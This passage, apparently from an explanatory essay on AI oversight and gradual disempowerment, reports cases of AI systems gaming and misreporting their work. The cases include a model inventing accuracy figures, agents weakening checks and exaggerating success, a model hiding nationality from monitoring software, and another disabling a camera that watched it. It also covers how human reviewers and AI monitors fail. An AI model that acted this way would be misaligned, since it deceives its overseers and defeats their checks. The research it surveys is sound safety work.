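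Better training therefore can't solve the whole problem. Even if Magma trained Alex perfectly, Alex's owners could remove the requirement to ask, for the same commercial reasons that apply to human staff. And a careful firm that keeps the requirement may still be using a model that learned elsewhere to care about scores.

### What training on results has taught models

Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score in a way that its designers would not want. In one harmless case, OpenAI rewarded a model for a "nerdy" personality, and answers that mentioned goblins happened to score higher, so its models began to bring up goblins all the time. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this case and more serious ones.

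To test whether rewards cause the problem, researchers need to compare similar models that were trained differently. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on office-style computing tasks that left room for shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples, took an improper shortcut in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which developers built from the same base model with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. All of the two models' training after the base model differed, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

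In one case that resembles the worry about quarterly reports, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small statistical model and report its accuracy. It made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file. Its reasoning described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". The submission passed the automatic checks, and Thaman caught it only because a separate, hidden test recomputed the results.

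A model that does good work to get a high score behaves the same as one that does it because the user asked, until the two aims conflict. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI created such a conflict in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They made two copies of each of several versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in its training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader, the software that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task at all costs. They trained the other on invented documents in which the grader rewards honesty. They then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

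| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it predicted would score well. Both versions came from the same training run, so this is strong evidence that reward training can make a model do what it predicts the grader will reward. However, the run was meant only to improve ability and included no safety training, so the percentages don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

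METR (2026) found the same problem in a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measure of the model's ability. According to R&D World, OpenAI's own documentation also acknowledges the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". METR found it somewhat reassuring that people had noticed the misbehaviour, and said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

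Cheating also happens outside tests. Rogero reports that the research group Transluce examined coding sessions with real users and found that agents often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained severe cases. Rogero also reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal company system for over two months before a crash revealed it in July 2026. OpenAI fixed the weakness and kept training the models, which later that month attacked the AI repository Hugging Face, apparently to get answers to tests.

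More training on the same rewards doesn't necessarily help. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), small language models playing simple grid games found a high-scoring strategy before they had tried the safe one, and further training entrenched the habit. Models with up to 14 billion parameters behaved the same way as models a tenth of the size.

Some evidence is encouraging. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took an improper shortcut on Thaman's standard tasks. Making the tasks harder to exploit cut the overall rate of shortcuts by 88%, and the models completed as many tasks as before. But some models that behaved well on the standard tasks cheated more on versions where honest solutions were harder to find. Studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Of the three that Rogero compares most directly, two found that they generally do, though OpenAI's models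 were an exception in one and Anthropic's in the other. The third found the opposite.

People discovered nearly all of these cases because they had a second way to check the work, such as a hidden test or a log of what the agent did. A firm that looks only at quarterly profit has given up most of these checks.

### Rewarding the steps

Process-based rewards keep people involved in choosing how a task is done. Researchers tried them on mathematics problems in 2022 and 2023, scoring each line of a solution as well as the final answer. Scoring each step is not enough for a longer task, because if training adds up the scores for all the steps, a model can still gain by taking a slightly worse step now that makes a high score easy to get later.

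*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed a remedy called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training is myopic, or short-sighted, because each action is trained only on the reward for that action, so nothing that happens later can strengthen it. A model trained this way would normally be bad at planning, so an overseer adds a score for how useful the action seems likely to be for the rest of the task. The overseer gives this score without seeing what the action leads to.

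In a made-up example, a model first writes tests for a computer program and then writes the program, which scores well if it passes the tests. The overseer gives thorough tests 0.8 and easy tests 0.7. The program scores 0.5 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the easy ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two scores, for a total of 1.3 with thorough tests and 1.7 with easy ones, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA uses only the overseer's scores at the first step, 0.8 and 0.7, so the model learns to write thorough tests.

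Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with Gemini 1.5 Flash. After ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivial tests and bad programs that got high scores. The model trained with MONA got lower scores, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. This worked even though the overseer had not assessed how thorough the model's tests were, because MONA did not reward the model for making them easy.

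In a second experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality without the monitoring software detecting it, and scored higher than it could have without using nationality. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

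The third setting was a grid game in which the model was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to disable the camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data released with the original study, the model did this in 91.5% of games with ordinary training and in none with MONA.

The main drawback of MONA is that a model can't learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later called it brilliant. An overseer would have given it a low score, so a program trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. The performance lost in the loan experiment came entirely from discrimination, so it shouldn't be regretted,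 but in drug research a model trained with MONA might fail to find a treatment.

A developer can compromise by training the system to look a few steps ahead. In the grid game, looking further ahead improved performance up to a point, but then the cheating returned. In January 2025, before the incidents that Rogero describes, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of that time, because they thought people could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

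MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. Each step must therefore be small enough that the overseer can judge it and the model cannot do unacceptable damage in it. That could be a severe restriction on a system that does a month's work between checks.

But approval doesn't have to keep up with the agent's speed. During training, an overseer can spend an hour on an action that takes the model a second, or even commission a research project about it. The model can later act quickly, using the habits people approved. This makes process-based reward much more practical for slow overseers than approving every action after deployment. But Alex keeps learning once deployed, so somebody would have to approve its new habits too.

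### When people cannot judge the steps

Extra time doesn't help an overseer who lacks the knowledge to judge a step. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Cotra considers a fact about chemistry that Alex understands and no human does. People who want to reward an honest answer about it can't tell which answer is honest. They could reward honesty only when they are sure which answer is honest, but then a small part of the training would reward honesty while all of it rewarded results.

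The overseer will be tempted to wait and see how a step turns out before approving it, which would bring back outcome-based reward. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan experiment by basing approval of each summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made. The model soon learned to pass on nationality again, even though its training was still short-sighted. The shift toward rewarding results that Cotra describes would therefore undo MONA too if Magma's overseers began to approve whatever had raised profits before.

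Overseers can also get help by asking the agent to explain each step, although this gives it more opportunity to learn explanations that sound good. Or they can set up a prediction market, where traders bet on how well the step will score. Farquhar and colleagues point out that traders who noticed hidden information about nationality in a loan summary would correctly bet on a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without learning why.

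Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid game with software that had learned to tell good behaviour from cheating. With the best version of this software, the model didn't cheat, but it did what it should in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% under a perfect overseer. This was a small pilot with very little training, so the model had hardly learned to play. More training might have improved its play or brought the cheating back. The software learned from examples of good behaviour and cheating, and nobody can supply examples of a kind of cheating that people haven't yet recognised.

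The best reason for optimism is that approval doesn't have to be perfect. In the grid game, MONA still worked when Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's forecasts, though when the errors were large they had to train the agent to look further ahead. People can also evaluate many plans they could never have produced. A purchasing manager who doesn't know how an agent found a new supplier can still judge whether visiting the factory before signing a contract is sensible. But shared errors don't cancel out as random ones do. If every overseer has the same mistaken belief about what makes a good supplier, the training will reinforce it each time.

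Beyond that point, Magma could refuse to reward steps that its people can't judge. Those people would still choose the means, but Alex would never learn some of the most profitable plans. A rival that rewarded results would report higher profits, and investors would have trouble telling from its accounts whether its agents had found better plans or ways to make profits look higher than they were.

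## When a person approves but does not decide

An overseer who signs off on steps they cannot judge gives only nominal approval, but is still recorded as the person who decided. One signature shows very little about whether approval was nominal, which is why outsiders can't tell whether people or Luna really dismissed the employee at Andon Market. Over hundreds of decisions, though, nominal approval leaves measurable signs.

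### Signs of nominal approval

The easiest sign to measure is the time a person spends on each case. Someone who reads 250 words a minute reads about 83 words in 20 seconds and five words in 1.2 seconds. If judging a case takes more reading than that, the approval is nominal. A long recorded time is less informative, because a case can sit in a queue for hours and then get only a glance.

The refusal rate alone is a poor measure of how carefully someone reviews proposals. A reviewer who refuses 3% may be inattentive, or may have an adviser who is right 97% of the time. Suppose 30 of 1,000 proposals are bad. A careful reviewer refuses 30, and 27 of those are bad. A bored reviewer also refuses 30, but picks them at random, so on average only about one is bad. An employer can tell these reviewers apart by planting errors and counting how many each one catches.

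A reviewer who catches every error may still control little if somebody else chose what to show them. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), by the company executive Tony Bader, gives the example of a recruiter who reviews a shortlist drawn up by AI. If the software has cut 200 applicants to five, the recruiter has no say about the other 195, however closely they study the five. Bader recommends that firms record what the system ranked, filtered and set as the default, as well as who approved the result.

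### Approving targets in Gaza and Iran

*'Lavender'*, a 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, is based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli army used the AI system Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza, and the system marked as many as 37,000 people. Early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the target was male (extract in Longreads, 2024).

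That check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man who had nothing to do with Hamas. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) cites the investigation's figure of a 10% error rate for Lavender. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and the check would have removed almost none of the men among them.

The Israeli military replied that the system only gives advice and that people make the key decisions. Both accounts could be true if the approvals were a formality. The evidence is limited because the officers were anonymous and the 20-second figure is one person's description of normal practice, not a measured average.

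The army's lack of time was partly its own choice, because it could have assigned more people or bombed more slowly. A hundred officers dividing up the 37,000 names could have spent an hour on each in a little over nine weeks.

The United States has since used AI for targeting at a faster pace. It went to war with Iran alongside Israel on 28 February 2026, using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that analyses satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes.

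A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that is the pace of the whole campaign, not the time anyone spent on a particular target. If 50 teams had worked around the clock, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Planners may also have examined many of the first day's targets long before the war. The campaign's pace therefore made nominal approval a serious risk, but doesn't prove that it happened. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely done what their programmers intended and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics gave a similar warning at a hearing in Washington.

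One American airstrike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, where a UN mission reported 157 deaths. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), David Petraeus, a retired general who once commanded US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, said in October he believed a person had made the final decision. Petraeus did not command this war, and the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

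Even if Petraeus is right, the officer in Gaza also made a final decision, after 20 seconds. To determine who really chose the school, the inquiry would have to establish how long the reviewer had, what they saw besides the recommendation, and how often reviewers had rejected Maven's recommendations before.

### Refusing insurance claims in 1.2 seconds

A person can approve a decision without really making it, even when no AI is involved. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, showing that its doctors refused over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

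The software was much simpler than a language model. More than a decade earlier, Cigna had drawn up a list, known as PXDX, of the tests and procedures it accepted for each illness. A computer compared each claim with the list and flagged any mismatch. A doctor then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 cases took ten seconds.

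At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. ProPublica later reported that Cigna's target for reviewing a request for advance approval was four minutes, and that some of the company's doctors complained this was too short to do the job well. At four minutes each, the same refusals would take 20,000 hours, or ten years of one doctor's work. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the team behind the list, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would be inefficient and would mean hiring many more doctors.

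Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors refused claims without examining them. It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine tests, and that the reviews came after treatment, so no patient lost care.

Appeals let people correct some wrong refusals. Nick van Terheyden, a patient who was also a doctor, appealed Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. But Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. A low number of appeals was no evidence that the refusals were right, because many people will pay a few hundred dollars to avoid months of letters.

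Real authority over these claims belonged to the people who wrote the list, not to the computer, and Cigna's doctors had almost none. In 2014 Cigna officials added a test for nerve damage to the list after estimating that the company would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. They had also noted that the change would annoy customers. They understood the decision, had time to make it and could have decided otherwise, so it passes all three tests of control, whether or not it was a good decision.

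### How people supervise AI agents at work

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does from when it receives a user's message until it stops.

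Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, since half of all turns last under about 45 seconds, which is short enough for a person to watch easily. But Anthropic cannot show that the interventions are better timed, because it knows why people interrupted but not whether they interrupted the turns that needed it. In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would need more interruptions anyway.

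Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. All these data come from one company's models, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test a result before they use it.

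*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%. Meanwhile, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which Yu and colleagues attribute mostly to longer queues.

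Rising approval could mean that reviewers had stopped paying attention or that they had correctly learned to trust the agents. Yu and colleagues favour the first explanation, habit, because reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect as closely as before. This argument isn't conclusive, since better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. Stronger evidence for habit is that approval rose with each reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the calendar date. If the agents had improved, new reviewers would have become more approving too. However, even the most experienced reviewers approved fewer than half of submissions outright.

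Supervision of this kind is spreading beyond software. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) describes an MIT study of more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing, for which researchers interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025. Workers increasingly oversaw processes they used to carry out by hand. The study found no consistent change in the skills these jobs required, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude and likewise found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's roles.

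Interviews like these can show that people have become supervisors, but not how well they supervise. Both studies also cover companies that had chosen to use AI, and the companies in Anthropic's study were its own customers. Armstrong and Shah warn that workers have an incentive to pass along AI output that looks impressive but contains errors. They suggest that employers plant random errors and reward workers who notice them.

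### What happens when somebody plants an error

Anthropic ran a test of this kind before it changed Claude Code's default setting in August 2026, and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Ordinary users approved 97% of requests to run a command. That might be reasonable, because most commands are safe, so Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a further study. They knew the study was about coding, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one routine request on screen with a clearly dangerous command.

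Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the dangerous command. The block rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The later rate is close to the 3% of all requests that ordinary users refuse. This comparison is rough because the testers and users were different people doing different work, but it suggests that an approval late in a long session is almost no evidence that the command is safe.

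Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI system checks each action. It blocked 937 of them. The published figures make it possible to work out how the two kinds of reviewer overlapped:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode alone stopped 89.0% of the dangerous commands. Adding the human reviewer would have raised this to 89.6%.

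The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people guarding their own files might do better. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many safe ones auto mode would have blocked. Anthropic was also explaining a change to its own product. Its data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But people had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

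If these results hold up, having a second AI system check the first protects people better than requiring them to approve every command with a click. Users give up control over individual commands, but they had little real control over those anyway. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its silence, even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a 1999 experiment in which Linda Skitka and colleagues tested this tendency with simulated flight tasks. People whose automated aid sometimes failed to warn them missed 41% of the problems, while people with no aid missed 3%. Both groups could see the same instruments, but many people with the aid had come to rely on it instead of looking.

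Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by an AI system's wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy was still only 46%, compared with 82% when the suggestion was right.

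Time pressure makes this worse. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) found that people relied less on the AI's suggestion as a starting point when given more time to decide. The paper proposed giving people extra time for cases where the AI is least confident. This is a sensible way to divide scarce attention, but it leaves people with the least time for cases where the AI is confident and wrong.

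### Decisions in private life

People also approve AI's choices outside work, often with no deadline. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

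According to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, only about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and one in 6,000 to distort their actions. Moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In one group of conversations, people asked for complete romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and the model supplied the wording, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before replying. The users appeared to send the messages with little or no change.

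Each of these people could take as long as they wanted, was free to refuse, and knew far more than the model about their own relationship. Speed therefore can't explain why they let it decide. Some people who sent messages written by Claude later regretted it and felt that the words were not their own.

A single conversation rarely reveals what somebody values or what they did next, so the study mostly measures risk. It found signs of actual distorted action in only 0.018% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues regard this as a minimum because few people return to tell a chatbot they regret following its advice. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. A person's satisfaction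 is therefore poor evidence that they made the decision themselves.

### Who made the major decisions

In each of the cases with the shortest reviews, somebody higher up had already made a decision that left the reviewers with little to decide. The Israeli army authorised its officers to adopt Lavender's lists. Cigna's officials chose which tests to put on the company's list. Donald Trump ordered the attack on Iran, and American leaders chose how fast to fight. None of them had to answer a machine within seconds. These cases are good evidence that people lose control of individual decisions when the volume is high, but this happened because senior people handed over that control, not because AI systems bypassed them.

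Leaders can also keep control of a major decision and make it badly. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that targeting systems produce as many targets as possible but don't address whether striking more targets faster leads to victory. Feldstein thinks leaders confused striking more targets with winning. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. People still controlled strategy when they used Maven, but a rapidly growing count of destroyed targets may have made strategy easier to neglect.

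People do seem to pay more attention when a proposal covers more. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users who approved 97% of single commands rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented before starting work. A plan shapes many later commands, so it is something like a major decision within one task. But users may reject a plan because it is too long or they have changed their minds. Anthropic's experiment also planted dangerous commands, not bad plans, so nobody yet knows how many of the 61% of plans that users accept are bad.

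The signs of nominal approval are much harder to use for the major decisions of a company or a state. A board may consider one large merger in ten years, which is too few to calculate a refusal rate, and no one would propose a deliberately bad merger to test whether the directors noticed. Time per case is also little help, because if an AI system found the target, wrote the valuation and drafted the alternatives, directors who spent a month on the merger may only have chosen among options that the system selected. To check for this, the company would need a few people to look for alternatives without seeing the system's list, and the directors would have to be willing to wait for them.

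## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence without a takeover

If a board has its own people spend weeks looking for alternatives to a merger, it can lose deals to rival boards that skip this step and accept whatever their AI systems recommend. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power. The paper first circulated in January 2025 and appeared that July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

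The argument has five premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without people's work, taxes and consent.
2. AI systems become able to do the work, so the institutions need people less.
3. Competition punishes organisations that keep people involved when AI is cheaper or better.
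4. A loss of influence in one area causes losses in the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.
5. Beyond some point, people can't recover the influence they have lost.

Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could end in human extinction, because keeping billions of people alive takes a lot of resources and people would no longer be in a position to demand them.

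People have influence because institutions need them, but they are less likely to notice this than the influence they have through votes and purchases. A government that ignored an election would still need clerks to collect taxes and soldiers to obey orders, and enough of them might refuse. No law protects a government's need for clerks the way laws protect the right to vote, because until now nothing has threatened that need.

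Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, mostly agrees with the argument in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, but thinks it is generous to say that institutions serve people "fairly well". Many serve people terribly, and rich societies survive this because they can absorb a lot of waste. Dictators have also oppressed the workers and soldiers they depended on. A ruler who needs people's labour therefore has to do little more than keep them alive and able to work, and avoid provoking a revolt. If machines replaced the workers and soldiers, people would lose even that protection.

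### From wages to political voice

In an imaginary country, workers earn most of the income, and the government taxes wages at 30% and income from capital, such as profits and rent, at 15%. AI then doubles national income but takes over most jobs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | $1,000 billion | $2,000 billion |
| Wages | $600 billion | $200 billion |
| Income from capital | $400 billion | $1,800 billion |
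| Tax from wages | $180 billion | $60 billion |
| Tax from capital | $60 billion | $270 billion |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 75% | 18% |

The government now collects $330 billion instead of $240 billion, so it could look after everyone better. But it has much less to fear from its workers. A month-long general strike would once have cost the government $15 billion in wage tax and shut down most firms. Now it would cost $5 billion, and many firms would keep running. If the owners of a third of the capital threaten to move abroad, they put $90 billion a year in tax at risk, up from $20 billion. A minister deciding between cheap electricity for data centres and cheap electricity for homes has a new reason to side with the owners.

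The owners can also spend some of their gains on campaigns and media companies that argue for keeping the capital tax at 15%. If the tax stays at 15%, they have more to spend on the next campaign. A shift away from people in the economy, the state or culture can therefore reinforce the shift in the other two.

However, every adult in this country still has a vote. Raising the capital tax to 25% would bring in another $180 billion, as much as the whole wage tax used to. Lower wages therefore don't automatically reduce people's political influence. Voters can keep that influence if they use it while governments still respect election results.

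Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments can live on oil revenue instead of taxing workers. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong democratic institutions can survive when a government has less need to tax workers. But oil states still need people as soldiers, police and officials, so they don't show what would happen if a state needed almost nobody.

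Mowshowitz also doubts that political voice depends much on paying tax. The example of pensioners supports this view, since they have largely stopped working but still have a great deal of political influence in most democracies. But they vote alongside working relatives who expect to become pensioners themselves. If nearly everyone lived on payments from the state, fewer voters would have any bargaining power beyond their vote.

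### Past automation made people richer

The chain begins with falling wages, but past automation is a good reason to doubt that wages will fall for long. Around 1900, roughly four in ten American workers were on farms. Machines made food cheap, and people moved into factories, offices and hospitals. Fewer than one in fifty workers are on farms now, and the descendants of those earlier farm workers are far richer.

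They could move because there were still many useful things that machines couldn't do. The disempowerment argument concerns AI that can do nearly all of those things too, so a displaced buyer who retrained as an accountant would find AI already doing that work. AI has not reached that point. Even the best agent in the freelance test described earlier failed most of its projects. Some jobs, such as nursing or the priesthood, may also last because many people want a human to do them.

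Even when automation ends well, the transition can be long. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Wages later caught up, as employers needed more and more workers and workers were gaining the right to vote and form unions. The history of automation is therefore good evidence that people benefit when they keep their bargaining power, but weak evidence about what happens without it.

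### What speed adds

Most of this argument would hold even if AI worked no faster than people. An AI buyer that worked at human speed but cost a tenth as much would still replace human buyers, and the government would lose the tax on their wages.

Speed makes it more expensive to keep people involved, because the faster an AI agent works, the more output a firm loses each time the agent waits for a reviewer. Speed also leaves people less time to respond as they lose influence. A country that votes every four years holds ten elections during a forty-year shift, but only one or two during a five-year shift. Gradual disempowerment may take only five to ten years, according to a summary by Benjamin Todd that Mowshowitz cites, and Mowshowitz thinks people could lose the ability to reverse course even sooner. A parliament could use AI to draft laws faster, but voters would still need time to notice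 that their bargaining power was shrinking and to agree on what to do.

### Two firms that would both rather keep their reviewers

The argument depends most on competition, which is meant to explain why people would give up influence they want to keep. Mowshowitz thinks the paper should also state explicitly the assumption that organisations which let their AI systems act without supervision will beat those that don't. Whether this is true depends on what supervision costs and what it prevents.

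Suppose the wholesaler and its only rival both use AI agents to negotiate with customers, and both have people review the agents' contracts. Each makes a profit of $10 million a year. A firm that stopped reviewing would save $1 million in salaries but lose $3 million through bad contracts, leaving it $2 million worse off. However, it could answer customers within a minute instead of the next morning. If its rival kept reviewing, the faster firm would take business worth $5 million in profit from it.

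| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler keeps review | both make $10 million | wholesaler $5 million, rival $13 million |
| Wholesaler drops review | wholesaler $13 million, rival $5 million | both make $8 million |

Whatever the rival does, the wholesaler makes $3 million more by dropping review, and the same is true for the rival. If both drop review, they make $8 million each, instead of the $10 million each they would have made by keeping their reviewers. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The unreviewed contracts may also harm customers.

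In this example, each firm drops review only because the $5 million of business that changes hands exceeds the $2 million net cost of dropping it. If most customers were willing to wait until morning and only $1 million changed hands, each firm would do better by keeping its reviewers. So competition doesn't always push people out, and it can reward the more careful firm when mistakes are expensive. But the amount that changes hands is likely to grow as customers start using agents that compare offers within seconds.

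The firms might also learn to cooperate. If the wholesaler drops review and its rival follows a year later, the wholesaler gains $3 million in the first year and then loses $2 million a year, compared with cooperating. By the end of the third year it is worse off overall. A patient manager who expected this would keep the reviewers, provided the rival could tell fairly quickly if they were gone. Cooperation is harder with 20 firms, since any one of them could drop review. A law that fined firms more than $3 million a year for skipping review would solve the problem for both firms, if the authorities could detect violations.

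Competition can also remove people from decisions without any manager changing their mind about human review. Suppose firms that don't review their agents' decisions have 5% of a market and grow by 20% a year, while the other firms stay the same size. After about 16 years, the firms without review have half the market, even if every other firm still reviews its agents' decisions. If the firms without review double in size every year instead, this takes a little over four years.

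### Armies that cannot afford to wait

Losing this contest puts a firm out of business, but for a country it may mean losing a war. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that states in an arms race have strong incentives to build systems for speed, efficiency and lethality. Military leaders will conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster, potentially cheaper and free of human limitations. Keeping human operators may even look irresponsible on national security grounds.

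This prediction about military planners comes from researchers rather than the planners themselves, but American plans are consistent with it. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon strategy for linking forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks. The strategy uses AI to analyse incoming information with increasing speed and autonomy, so that commanders can decide sooner. Commanders keep their role, but they will depend increasingly on what the software presents.

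Rival armies differ from rival firms in one way that favours human control. A firm gains when its competitor makes an expensive mistake, but a country does not gain when its enemy launches missiles by mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had registered reflected sunlight as launches. The United States was safer because the Soviet system included a person who doubted the warning. Fujimoto and Benz therefore suggest that each country might insist that its adversaries keep people in control.

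In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is an easier promise to make than one about ordinary combat, since few leaders want to delegate a nuclear launch. Such promises are also hard to verify. Under a nuclear treaty of the 1980s, inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. Nobody has a comparable instrument for telling whether a person or a program made a targeting decision, and a state could switch from one to the other with a software update.

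### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

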